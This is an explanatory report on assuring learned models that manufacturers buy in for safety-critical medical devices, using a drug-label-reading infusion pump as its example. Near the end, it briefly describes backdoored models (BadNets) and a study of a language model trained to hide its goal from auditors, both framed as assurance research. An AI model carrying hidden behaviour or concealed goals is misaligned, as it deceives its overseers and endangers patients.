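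They also report a quiz that 44 people took at a conference on medical-device cybersecurity in Boston in October 2025. When asked whether they used pre-trained models in developing devices, 30% said yes, 61% said no and 9% were unsure. The next question was what kind of component such a model is.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| An AI component | 43% |
| A SOUP item under IEC 62304 | 34% |
| An integrated software item | 14% |
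| Other | 6% |

St John Lynch and colleagues see this as evidence that the industry doesn't know how to classify these models, but the quiz is weak support for that conclusion. The answers overlap, since a bought-in model can be both an AI component and SOUP, so some people who chose "AI component" may have understood the rules. The audience were security specialists at one event, and the printed shares add up to only 97%. Even in a random sample of 44, the 34% figure would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The researchers call the quiz an early indicator.

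Their argument about the standards is stronger than their survey. They found no work under way at the international or European standards bodies on pre-trained models for healthcare, and proposed publishing their own checklist as a technical report, which would be guidance, not a requirement. Many of its questions are about how much documentation the supplier provides. If the supplier provides none, they recommend worst-case testing, but they don't define the worst case, and defining it is the hardest part when a model's function is unknown.

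### Attempts to supply the missing records

A model card is a short document that states what a model is for, what data its developers used, how well it performs for different groups and where it fails. Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019, and St John Lynch and colleagues note that the FDA has since included it in the appendix of a guidance document. The most useful sections, on limitations and evaluation, are often empty. Liang and colleagues (2024) examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing models, and found that developers filled in the training section most consistently and these two among the least.

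An AI bill of materials lists details of a model, including its datasets, the model it was developed from and its exact version, in a form that software can search. CycloneDX and SPDX, two widely used formats for software inventories, added fields for this in 2023 and 2024. Such lists would have helped with IPnet, because hospitals and manufacturers could have searched them for the library's name. The list can also include a hash, a short code calculated from the file of weights. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so the pump's maker can use it to confirm that it has installed the file it tested. But the maker can't use the hash to check whether the vendor's list of datasets is complete or true.

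China has gone furthest in writing a standard specifically for these models. YY/T 1833.5-2024 is a voluntary standard for pre-trained models used in medical devices, and St John Lynch and colleagues used it to complete their own checklist. By their account, the provider should document the model's structure, training data, original task and baseline performance, give evidence of qualities such as robustness and repeatability, and submit the model itself for evaluation. To be repeatable, a model given the same input twice should produce the same number, a number within the same range, or text with the same meaning. Much of the work therefore falls to the provider, which has the information, whereas IEC 62304 assigns it to the device maker.

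Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to give firms that build on these models a description of each model's structure, abilities and limitations, and the type and source of its training data. Providers can still protect trade secrets, and most open-source models are exempt. A vendor of a specialised label reader might not count as a provider of a general-purpose model.

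All these documents depend on the supplier's honesty and diligence. Few device makers have enough influence to inspect how a large commercial model is trained in the way that a nuclear plant's survey team might inspect a supplier's work.

### Testing a model's ancestry

A buyer with access to the weights can check, without the supplier's help, whether one model derives from another. For example, the label reader's vendor might say it trained the model from scratch, while the pump's maker suspects the vendor adapted a free model with a known weakness.

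*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu et al., 2025) describes ways to test whether two models were trained independently. The tests rely on the fact that the units inside a network have no natural order. Swapping two units, along with all their connections, does not change the network's answers. If two models were trained independently, unit 17 of one has no particular relation to unit 17 of the other. A model adapted from another usually keeps its units in the original order, so the matching units remain similar.

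The test measures the similarity s₀ between the two models. It then shuffles the units of one model at random T times and measures the similarity after each shuffle, giving s₁ to s_T. The result is

p = (1 + number of shuffles with sᵢ ≥ s₀) / (T + 1)

With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, which two independent models would produce about once in 100 tests. In trials on all 210 pairs of 21 published models, the method identified every related pair.

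A vendor could defeat this test by shuffling the units before delivery. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed a second test, which first matches units by how they respond to the same inputs. It resists shuffling, and it also detected which parts of a larger model had gone into a smaller one. Unlike the first test, it does not give an exact probability.

If the vendor provides only a service, the buyer can instead compare the model's answers with those of its possible parent. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) measured how often the two models chose the same next word, and compared that rate with the rate for unrelated models. In tests on more than 600 models, 90–95% of the matches they reported were real, and they found 80–90% of the derived models. A negative result therefore leaves a fair chance that the models are related.

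Knowing which model the label reader derives from gives the maker somewhere to look for reports of problems, though it doesn't show how the label reader will behave. It also helps when choosing diverse duplicates, since two label readers from different vendors may both derive from the same free model and misread the same labels.

### When the supplier changes the model

The vendor of a hosted model runs it on its own computers and can replace it at any time. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 the same questions in March and June of that year. Its accuracy in telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84% to 51%. The share of its programming answers that would run directly fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the later version added formatting marks around the code.

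Critics replied that the model's behaviour had changed without its abilities necessarily getting worse. In a safety-critical product, a change in behaviour can still cause problems. If the label reader began to output "morphine (sulfate)" instead of "morphine sulfate", it would still be reading the label correctly, but the pump's comparison with the doctor's order could fail.

Behaviour can also change while the model stays the same. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that three faults in the systems that run its models had made some answers worse over several weeks. In the worst hour, one fault affected 16% of requests to one model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) tested 31 commercial services that offered versions of Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave a different distribution of answers from Meta's published weights. Hosts often compress a model to save money and may not tell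 customers.

Some vendors let customers keep a fixed version, which is called version pinning. This helps, but vendors eventually retire old versions and a pump may stay in service for ten years, so the maker would have to qualify each replacement on the vendor's timetable. A downloaded model that runs on the pump avoids most of these problems and also works when the network fails.

A maker that must use a hosted model can rerun a fixed set of tests every night. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) recounts that the consultancy proposed this to the FDA in 2024. How well it works depends on the size of the change. Suppose that a new version misreads an extra one label in 500. A nightly test of 1,000 representative labels would then have an 86% chance of showing at least one new error:

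1 − (1 − 1/500)^1,000 ≈ 0.86

If the new version misreads an extra one in 10,000 inputs, the nightly test has a less than 10% chance of detecting the change, which could go unnoticed for weeks. Even when the test does detect it, it does so up to a day late, after the pump has used the new version on patients. A contract that requires notice before any update would be more useful than the nightly test, if the vendor honours it.

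### The FDA's discussion paper

In August 2026 the US regulator, the FDA, asked for advice on these problems. Its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* concerns devices that use generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other content. The document would cover the pump if the label reader were a general model that produced text from an image of the label, but probably not if the model only picked a name from a fixed list of drugs.

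The paper has no legal force. The FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no policy change, and leaves open whether the agency has the legal authority to do what the paper describes. The law firm Covington writes in its summary, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), that formal policy could take several months or years. The FDA published a similar paper on AI in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later.

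The proposed framework grades risk by how independently a function acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The pump's label reader would carry more risk if the pump started automatically after a match than if a nurse had to confirm the drug first. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other firms adapt or call from their own products. According to Innolitics, the FDA would evaluate the finished device as users will encounter it, "and not the foundation model standing alone". This approach suits a buyer without development records because the buyer can produce the evidence it relies on, though that evidence must still cover the model's unknown function.

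For the unknown origin, the FDA suggests voluntary Foundation Model Device Master Files. A master file is an existing arrangement in which a supplier gives the agency confidential information, and device makers refer to it in their own applications with the supplier's permission. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), another law firm's summary, lists what a file could contain:

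- the model's architecture and the source of its training data
- known limitations and ways in which it fails
- test results on healthcare tasks and for different groups of patients
- safety guardrails
- commitments about updates, and whether audit logs are available

A master file would not amount to approval of the model for any medical use, and the pump's maker would still have to prove that the pump is safe. FDA reviewers could read about the model's weaknesses but the maker could not, so the model would remain SOUP to the maker, which would have to design its protection and tests without knowing those weaknesses.

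Suppliers may also see little reason to take part. The FDA refers to their "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. Innolitics thinks suppliers could use disclosure to attract medical customers. That seems plausible for a small vendor that specialises in healthcare, but less so for a company that earns most of its revenue elsewhere.

The FDA also asks how makers should detect and respond to a supplier's updates. A maker could repeat the original tests after every change and compare the results. It could also use a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes so that the maker can make them without a new application. Hall Render doubts that makers can fully specify changes to generative AI in this way. Doing so is even harder when the supplier decides what to change, because the pump's maker can't describe an update it doesn't know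 about.

More controversially, the agency asks whether it could accept greater uncertainty before approval in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this trade because a study before approval measures only one version, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. The consultancy earns money by helping firms obtain clearance, but its point about versions is sound. For a pump, the trade looks much less attractive, since a single wrong drug can kill before anyone has reviewed the data. The trade would suit a product whose errors do little harm and are easy to reverse.

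The comment period closed on 19 October. RAPS's *GenAI*, from a professional society for regulatory specialists, counts more than 500 comments and describes widely differing advice. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and suppliers of foundation models, supports the two risk measures. But it wants clearer criteria for applying them, and tests of specific tasks instead of general "competency". It also warns that a grid with sharp boundaries would encourage firms to design products around those boundaries rather than the actual risk.

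Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that healthcare providers want technology companies to be responsible for the safety of these devices, because the companies are best placed to evaluate them. Two companies fit that description for the pump: its maker, which knows how hospitals use it, and the model's vendor, which knows how it trained the model. According to St John Lynch and colleagues, the Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, had earlier asked the FDA to exempt suppliers of foundation models from its quality-system rules. If the FDA agreed, responsibility would stay with the pump's maker, which knows less about the model than the vendor does.

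Sources disagree about whether any medical device now on sale uses generative AI in a regulated way. MedTech Dive reports that none does, but Innolitics names a product with a language model, from a company called UpDoc, that the FDA cleared in December 2025. Innolitics describes the product as conversational on the outside with a fixed protocol inside, a design that resembles a wrapper. The two sources may therefore differ mainly over what counts as regulated use.

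### Rules in other industries

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) published ten principles for machine learning in January 2025, one of which is that developers should keep test data separate from training data. A buyer may be unable to do this. If the pump's maker tests the label reader on photographs from the internet, the vendor may already have used the same photographs in training, which would make the score too high.

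Other industries have written more detailed documents, though most assume that the firm making the safety argument also controls the training.

| Industry | Document | Status | Main approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in December 2024 | Safety requirements for the model and its data, joined in a safety argument |
| Aviation | SAE ARP6983, also called EUROCAE ED-324 | Still a draft in 2025 | A development process for models that stop learning before they enter service |
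| General industry | ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Still a draft in 2025 | Requirements for AI in safety functions, with guidance and examples |

ISO/PAS 8800, which supplements ISO 26262, treats a dataset almost like a designed component, with its own requirements, checks and maintenance. A carmaker that trains its own pedestrian detector can specify how many photographs it needs of people at night or in wheelchairs, but one that buys a finished detector must get evidence about the training data from the supplier. Reconstructing that evidence from the model is much harder than reconstructing a specification from code, because the weights don't contain a readable list of the training examples.

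EASA, Europe's aviation safety agency, tells applicants in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning to compare a reused model's original purpose, operating conditions and performance with the new ones, and to check that adequate documentation exists. These steps closely follow the rules for previously developed software. For commercial models, applicants must also analyse unused functions and prepare to deactivate them.

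That last requirement makes sense for the networking library, whose maker can delete the web server. A general model that reads drug labels may also translate poems and give medical advice, and all of these abilities share the same weights. The pump's maker can restrict the model's inputs and outputs, but it has no dependable way to remove one ability without affecting the others. A small model trained only to read labels would be much easier to justify under this rule.

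General industry started from a more restrictive position. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above, and gives little other guidance on AI. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report that TS 22440 builds on, sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop class I technology under existing safety standards. Those standards are insufficient for class II, but additional methods can fill the gaps. For class III, nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods.

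The report separately grades how the product uses the technology, from making decisions within a safety function to having no effect on safety because it is adequately separated. The pump's maker can therefore change how strictly the rules apply without learning more about the model. If the label reader alone decides whether the bag matches the order, it is part of a safety function and needs the strongest evidence. If a barcode scanner makes that decision and the model only fills in the patient's record, the maker mainly has to show that the model can't interfere with the scanner or the motor.

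## Do testing, field history and inspection still work on a learned model?

Testing works on a learned model almost as well as on any other part, as long as the model and the mix of inputs stay the same. Field history works poorly, because a model has no list of separate faults to remove and each retraining produces a new component. Inspection works least well, because reading the code reveals very little and the mathematical proofs that might replace it have so far covered only fairly small models and narrow claims.

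### Testing the label reader

If the pump's maker shows the label reader 4,603 drug labels and it reads every one correctly, the rule for failure-free demands supports a claim, at 99% confidence, that it misreads fewer than 1 label in 1,000. The rule does not depend on how the component was built, so it applies to a learned model as well as to an alarm circuit.

If the label reader's weights are fixed and it keeps no data from one photograph to the next, it starts reading every label in the same state. Ladkin and Littlewood found that operating systems do not meet this condition.

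The claim does depend on which labels the maker tested. The overall error rate is an average over the different kinds of label, weighted by how common each kind is:

error rate = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + …

Here p is the share of labels of each kind and e is the model's error rate on that kind. In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) uses a similar weighting to define an acceptable failure rate. He points out that nobody can fully know the weights in a complex setting such as a public road. A measured failure rate is therefore always an approximation.

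Now suppose a drug company redesigns its packaging after the test. The new design appears on 5% of the hospital's labels, and the model misreads a tenth of those.

| Labels | Share of all labels | Error rate | Contribution to overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar packaging | 95% | Up to 0.1% | Up to 0.095% |
| New packaging | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| All labels | 100% | | Up to about 0.6% |

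The overall rate of misread labels can be six times the bound the test supported, even though the test was sound and the model has not changed. In a hospital that hangs 1,000 bags a day, that would mean about six misread labels a day.

Distribution shift is a change in the mix of inputs between testing and use. It affects conventional software too, as Ariane 5 showed. But an engineer can see from the rocket's code that horizontal speed matters, whereas nobody can list the input features a network relies on, so its maker can't easily tell which changes are harmless. In 2018 Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospital systems. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.93 on new X-rays from those systems but 0.82 on X-rays from a third. The network had also learned to recognise which hospital system an X-ray came from, which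 helps in guessing how common pneumonia is there but is not evidence about the patient's lungs.

If the maker knows about the new packaging, a small test can find the problem. A model that misreads a tenth of the new labels has a 99% chance of making at least one mistake in a test of 44. But the maker may not know that the packaging exists. The Good–Turing estimate, which engineers have applied to paths through the Linux kernel, can help by estimating how often unseen label designs will appear. If 10,000 labels collected from hospitals include 50 designs that appear only once, the chance that the next label has an unseen design is about 50 in 10,000, or 0.5%. This puts a bound on the harm that rare existing designs can do, but it doesn't account for a redesign next month.

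The arithmetic is also valid only if the tests are independent. Suppose the 4,603 photographs show only 460 different bags, each photographed about ten times. If the model always reads the same bag the same way, the maker has run only 460 tests, which support a claim of about 1 error in 100. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) drops the assumption of independence and includes a separate probability that a failure follows another failure, but for a label reader it is simpler to photograph more different bags.

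### Test questions that the model has already seen

*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) describes keeping test data separate from training data as a safeguard. The buyer of a closed model can't be sure the two are separate.

If half of the 4,603 labels were in the training data and the model has memorised them, only about 2,300 count as tests, and the maker can claim only an error rate of at most 1 in 500. If the model has memorised nine-tenths of them, the maker can claim only a rate of at most 1 in 100. The score is perfect in every case, so we can't tell from it which claim is justified.

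Leakage can be subtler than exact copying. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), a paper on verifying language models, cites an analysis by Cohen-Inger and colleagues, who attributed high scores partly to "superficial memorization of benchmark cues". When they reworded the questions in a popular benchmark without changing their meaning, 20 of 26 language models gave measurably different results. Scores fell by only about 2% on average, which would hardly matter when comparing chatbots, but a fall of 2 percentage points is twenty times the error rate that the pump's maker wants to rule out.

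The pump's maker can avoid most leakage by photographing its own labels after the vendor has frozen the model version. The maker doesn't need to avoid label designs that were in the training data, because the hospital will use many of the same designs. If the model is hosted, every test photograph goes to the vendor's computers. Unless the contract forbids the vendor from training on those photographs, the maker should assume that it needs new ones for the next version.

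### Where a model is easier to test than a conventional part

At ten labels a second, a computer could test the label reader on 4.6 million labels in a little over five days. If the model read them all correctly, the maker could claim fewer than 1 error in a million at 99% confidence, a lower error rate than even SIL 4 requires for functions used on demand. Testing the pump's pressure sensor to the same standard, at one simulated blockage a minute, would take almost nine years.

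Every label used in a test needs a known correct answer. Few companies could check millions of photographs by hand, but a simulator can take labels from the drug companies' artwork, add creases, glare and blur, and record the correct name automatically. Makers of self-driving cars have long used this approach. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports that by 2020 Waymo had driven over 20 million miles on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation.

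If the simulator never draws condensation on a cold bag, the test doesn't measure how well the model reads wet labels. Suppose 1 label in 10,000 is wet and the model misreads a tenth of those. Wet labels alone would then cause 1 error per 100,000 labels, ten times the claimed limit. The maker can partly check the simulator by comparing the model's error rates on simulated and real labels, but a sample of a few thousand real labels would probably contain no wet ones.

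Trials can also be repeated. The maker can keep every photograph from earlier tests and run each new version on the whole collection. It can add photographs from hospitals if it has permission to store them. Testing a version on a million photographs would take about 28 hours. Field hours for the networking library are much harder to reuse, because few users record every message and its timing.

Replaying recorded inputs works for testing a model that reads labels, because its answer doesn't affect the next label. It works less well for a model that steers a car, because a new version would steer differently and the camera would then capture different images from those in the recording. Testing that model requires a simulator that responds to its actions.

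### Why the field record restarts

Bishop and Bloomfield's worst-case formula assumes that engineers can count a program's faults and that developers can remove one without disturbing the others. Neither assumption fits a learned model. If the label reader confuses hydromorphone with morphine in dim light, the mistake could count as one fault or as a separate fault for every combination of font, angle and lighting.

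Retraining the model on photographs of dimly lit labels may correct the mistake but can also introduce new ones. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, observed that a slightly different training set can arbitrarily change a network's internal structure, which makes earlier safety assessments hard to reuse. Developers still train networks by gradually adjusting all the weights, so the problem remains.

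Field history counts only for the version that was in use, so a retrained model should start with no field hours. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) applies this rule to self-driving cars and calls for some road testing of each new version.

Even for a model that never changes, hospital records would be a biased sample of the label reader's mistakes. If the right bag is on the pump and the model misreads its label, the name doesn't match the doctor's order, so the pump sounds an alarm and a nurse notices. If the wrong bag is on the pump and the model misreads its label as the ordered drug, no alarm sounds and the infusion starts. The log would therefore contain many harmless errors and few of the ones that could kill a patient. To find the dangerous ones, someone would have to check a sample of the bags that the pump had accepted.

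### How much of the old record can be saved

Zhao and colleagues used conservative Bayesian inference, which takes the most pessimistic view of an assessor's prior beliefs, to work out how an assessor could carry some evidence from one version to the next. In their example, a company wants to be 95% confident that its self-driving car causes no more fatal accidents per mile than human drivers in the United States did in 2013, which was about one per 92 million miles.

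The last column below applies the same formulas to the label reader, with a limit of 1 error in 1,000 labels. The last two rows are for updates to an original version that has already passed the test in the second row.

| Belief before testing | Miles without a fatality | Labels without an error |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary rule) | 275 million | 2,995 |
| 90% sure that the rate is 100 times better than the limit | 69 million | 755 |
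| 10% sure of this | 476 million | About 5,200 |
| After an update, 99% sure that the new version is no worse | 19 million more | About 200 more |
| After an update, 80% sure of this | 170 million more | About 1,900 more |

If the assessor is 99% confident that the update is no worse than the original, the old record makes most of the new testing unnecessary. At 80% confidence, the update needs more testing than the original did. Zhao and colleagues explain that the assessor's strong belief about meeting the target applied only to the original version. For the update, the assessor has only the weaker belief that it is no worse. The same numbers apply when an unchanged model moves to a new city or, for the pump, a new hospital.

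The method works well for a company with good reasons for its beliefs. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these could come from a simple safety system around the model, which engineers can verify in the usual way. The buyer of a closed label reader would struggle to justify even 80% confidence that an update is no worse than the previous version, though rerunning archived photographs would give some support.

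### Estimating reliability from robustness

Another method uses information about how easily small changes to an input upset the model. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, divide all possible inputs into small cells. Each cell should be small enough for one answer to be right throughout it. The method then proceeds as follows:

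1. Estimate from existing data how often real inputs will fall in each cell.
2. Try random inputs within each cell and record the share that the model gets wrong.
3. Multiply the two figures for each cell and add up the results.

Dong and colleagues first tried this on a toy problem whose inputs were points in a square divided into 62,500 cells. The model's unweighted average error across the cells was 0.30%. Weighting the cells by expected use raised the average to 0.49%, because the model made most of its mistakes in a part of the square where real inputs often fell.

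However, the model got 1.8% of the ordinary test points wrong, more than three times the weighted estimate. Dong and colleagues attribute the gap between the test error and the cell average to the model's robustness. But their method assumes that the data represent real use, in which case the test error should itself be a fair estimate of the failure rate. The way the method handles cells that contain no data may explain the gap. It treats the model's most common answer in such a cell as correct, so a cell in which the model is always wrong counts as having no errors. The pump's maker should be wary of using the lower figure.

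The method is harder to apply to photographs, because they have far too many possible cells. Dong and colleagues used a second learned model to compress each picture to a few numbers, then tested a random sample of cells. They tried this on two standard image collections, a simulated underwater robot and a real ground robot that recognised traffic signs. On the image collections, normally trained models had a higher average error in the cells than on ordinary tests, so the ordinary tests had made them look more robust than they were.

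Training a model on deliberately altered images usually improved its estimated reliability. But for the ground robot, it lowered a standard score for detecting signs from 0.98 to about 0.81, a loss of accuracy that might outweigh the gain in robustness. A vendor's claim that its model is "robust" therefore can't replace a test of the whole task.

### Why code coverage says little

A neural network's program multiplies and adds numbers in much the same order for every photograph, so one photograph can run nearly all of its code. The model's response depends on its weights, which code coverage does not measure. In 2017 Pei and colleagues found that ten random inputs ran all the code of the networks they studied but activated at most about a third of the artificial neurons.

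Researchers have proposed measuring how thoroughly a learned model has been tested by counting the neurons that the tests activate. However, a neuron that has been active once may behave differently with other inputs. Harel-Canada and colleagues reported in 2020 that tests designed to activate more neurons found fewer defects and used less natural images. For a model that reads labels, it is probably more useful to count the variations tested, such as fonts, languages and lighting conditions.

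Other forms of inspection have the same limitation. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) describes Astrée, a tool that aircraft makers use to prove that a program never makes run-time errors such as division by zero. It can handle a few million lines of code with very few false alarms. Such a tool could show that the label reader's program never crashes, but the program could still read "hydromorphone" as "morphine".

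Salay and colleagues reviewed the 34 techniques that ISO 26262 specified for individual software units. Some, such as a rule against using one variable name for several purposes, had no equivalent in a trained network. Black-box methods and fault injection still applied. In fault injection, engineers cut connections in the network or change weights at random. For the pump, this could show whether the surrounding software detects a damaged model.

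### What formal verification had reached by 2026

Formal verification can prove that a network behaves correctly for every input in a region, including inputs nobody has tested. In the most common version, engineers take one photograph and prove that the model's answer stays the same as long as no colour value in the picture changes by more than a small amount ε.

A tool does this by calculating ranges instead of single values. For example, if a neuron computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1, so it is positive for every allowed input. The tool repeats this through every layer of the network. If the final range excludes a wrong answer, the proof is complete. Often the ranges become too wide to settle the question, so the tool splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again. The number of cases can grow enormously,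 which is why the network's size matters so much.

An annual competition gives a good picture of what the tools can do. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 13 tools on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, proving that the property being checked held in 1,982 cases and finding an input that violated it in the other 1,182.

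| Network | Adjustable numbers (parameters) | What the tools tried to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers, one for medical queries | About 4,000 | Rewording a sentence does not change its class |
| Aircraft collision advice | 13,000 | The advice meets safety rules over ranges of positions and speeds |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Tiny changes to a picture do not change the answer |
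| Image classifier with 200 categories | 3.6 million | As above |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | As above, from one pixel to the whole picture |

The winner's 94% success rate applies to the competition's problems, not to real products. Only 18 of those problems involved VGG-16, by far the largest network. The vision transformers use the same general design as many modern image models, but their creators made them unusually small so that the tools could handle them. They classified only about 60% of ordinary pictures correctly. The sentence classifiers relied on a much larger language model to turn each sentence into numbers, and the proof did not cover that model.

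If the label reader were a general model with 7 billion parameters, it would be about 50 times the size of VGG-16. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* takes a theoretical approach to language models, matching types of transformer with simpler mathematical machines that researchers already understand. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) seeks limits on the probability of unsafe behaviour, a more modest aim than proving that it never occurs.

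Models that are easier to verify can be less accurate. One network in the competition classified 83.5% of ordinary pictures correctly, but the winning tool could prove that the classification would stay correct for only 66% of the pictures if each colour value changed by up to 2/255, or about 0.8% of its range. The tool had not finished after 1,000 seconds on another 6.6% of the pictures.

For the label reader, a proof of this kind would cover slight camera noise but not a crease, a reflection or new packaging, all of which change many pixels by far more than 0.8%. It would show only that the answer stays the same when a given photograph changes slightly, so somebody must still check that the answer is right.

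The collision-avoidance networks are a better example of useful assurance. They have only five inputs, which describe the positions and motion of two aircraft, so engineers can write rules that cover whole regions of the sky. If the pump used a small network to adjust motor speed from pressure and flow, its maker could try to prove that no possible reading would push the speed above a limit. It would be much harder to write a comparable rule for every photograph of a drug label.

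Verification tools can have faults of their own. The competition recorded 94 wrong or unsupported results from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers created it in two months using an AI coding tool. Many tools also treat numbers as exact, but computers round them, so a proof may not quite match the program that runs. Ladner and colleagues hope that tools will eventually have to produce proofs that other software can check. Until then, the pump's maker would have to list the verification tool among its SOUP, as the developers of DUST-EXPERT did with their compiler.

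### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research tries to explain how a network reaches its answers. For the label reader, it might show that the model identifies one drug by the red stripe on its packaging instead of its printed name. The maker could then test the model on red-striped labels from other companies.

An explanation of a model's output can be plausible but wrong. Some tools produce a heat map of the parts of a picture that seem to matter most. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, and a few of these tools still produced almost the same maps. Engineers can check an explanation by experiment. For example, if a heat map suggests that a model identifies a drug by the name on its label, they can cover the name. If the model still identifies the drug, it must be using something else.

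Newer methods trace individual steps inside large language models. Anthropic's researchers reported in March 2025 that their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Such work can help find particular faults, but it is not enough for a safety argument, because an explanation of one answer may not apply to the next.

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that high confidence in a system has always required both testing and a thorough understanding of its design, and that such an understanding of learned models is infeasible at present. They would therefore rely as little as possible on the model and put simpler safeguards around it. They compare this approach with earlier methods for SOUP (Bloomfield also co-wrote the 2001 SOUP study). The alternative is to try to make the model itself trustworthy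 through careful training and examination, and they accept that many products will need some of both.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that a supplied model can pass the buyer's ordinary validation and still carry hidden behaviour. How much an examination can find depends on the access the supplier allows. In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a goal it did not disclose, then asked four teams to identify the goal. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only query the model, as a customer of a hosted service would, and failed.

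## Can a runtime monitor make a learned model safe to rely on?

A runtime monitor can make a learned model safe to rely on if it can check the model's output against a fixed limit or an independent source of information. If it can only flag unusual-looking inputs or low-confidence outputs, it will probably miss many errors and reject many correct outputs.

### Safe AI and safe use of AI

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) distinguish "safe AI" from "safe use of AI". Safe AI means making the model itself trustworthy, for example through careful training and built-in restrictions. Safe use of AI means designing the whole system so that it stays safe when the model is wrong. They want engineers and regulators to concentrate on safe use.

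Their reason is that nobody understands large learned models well enough to trust them in critical roles. Engineers should therefore treat a learned model as an untrusted black box and guard it with simpler parts they understand, much as Simplex guards an untrusted controller.

In their longer report, Bloomfield and Rushby consider three ways to make a system dependable: preventing faults, catching errors before they cause harm, and limiting the damage and recovering afterwards. They rule out prevention as the main strategy for learned models. Recovery suits products whose failures people can tolerate while the makers learn from them, so it doesn't suit an infusion pump. That leaves catching errors, which a monitor can do only if somebody has defined what counts as an error.

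### Guards that depend on learned perception

Most machines that use AI to act in the physical world build a picture of their surroundings from sensor data, then choose an action based on that picture. Conventional software can often check the action. For example, if an unmanned aircraft is safe anywhere inside a certain block of airspace, an ordinary navigation system can detect when it is about to leave and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back, both without AI.

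A self-driving car is harder to protect with a monitor. Conventional software can check whether a planned manoeuvre would hit any object in the car's model of the road, but Bloomfield and Rushby point out that "it does no good to run safety checks against a faulty model". If the perception system has missed a pedestrian, a manoeuvre that would hit them can still pass the check.

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018 illustrates the problem. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, as she walked her bicycle across the road. Over the next few seconds, the software switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, "other", a bicycle and unknown. Because of these changes, it never determined where she was heading. A guard that relied on the same software's output would have had no predicted path to check.

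The monitor could have its own simple sensors, such as a radar that triggers the brakes when something is close ahead. Engineers can verify this system, but it may brake hard for an empty cardboard box and do nothing about a car approaching from the side. More capable perception would need another learned model, which would be as hard to verify as the first.

A scene that is hard for one learned model is often hard for another, even when their designs and training data differ. Two such models should still make fewer errors together than either would alone, but, as with the pump's dose limiter, even a small share of common-cause failures would remove most of the benefit.

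Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend layers of protection. Nuclear plants have a control system for normal operation, a second system that keeps the plant within safe limits, and a shutdown system. Only the shutdown system has to meet the strictest safety target. The other two make an expensive emergency shutdown less likely. A car could likewise use a second learned model to catch most errors early, so that the crude emergency brake rarely has to act.

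The table applies five of their eight designs to the pump.

| Design | Version for the pump | Can engineers show that it is safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model alone | The label reader approves the bag | No |
| Guard that uses the model's output | A limiter looks up the maximum dose for the drug that the label reader named | No, because one misreading defeats both |
| Two different learned models | Two label readers must agree | Only with modest confidence |
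| Conventional guard with its own information | A barcode scanner must confirm the drug | Yes, if the barcodes are reliable |
| Two learned models and a conventional guard | Two label readers must agree, then the scanner confirms | Yes, and the scanner has fewer errors to catch |

### A dose can be checked more easily than a label

The pump's limiter needs only the motor speed and a maximum to check a dose. The label reader also has a simple rule: it must name the drug on the label. But a monitor would have to read the label to apply that rule, which is the task the maker bought the model to do.

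The limiter can't protect the patient from a misread label. Suppose the doctor orders morphine at 1 mg per ml, to run at 2 ml an hour, and the nurse hangs a bag of hydromorphone at the same concentration. If the model reads "morphine", the pump will run at a normal rate for morphine. Hydromorphone is at least five times as potent, so the patient could receive a dangerous overdose even though the rate passes every check.

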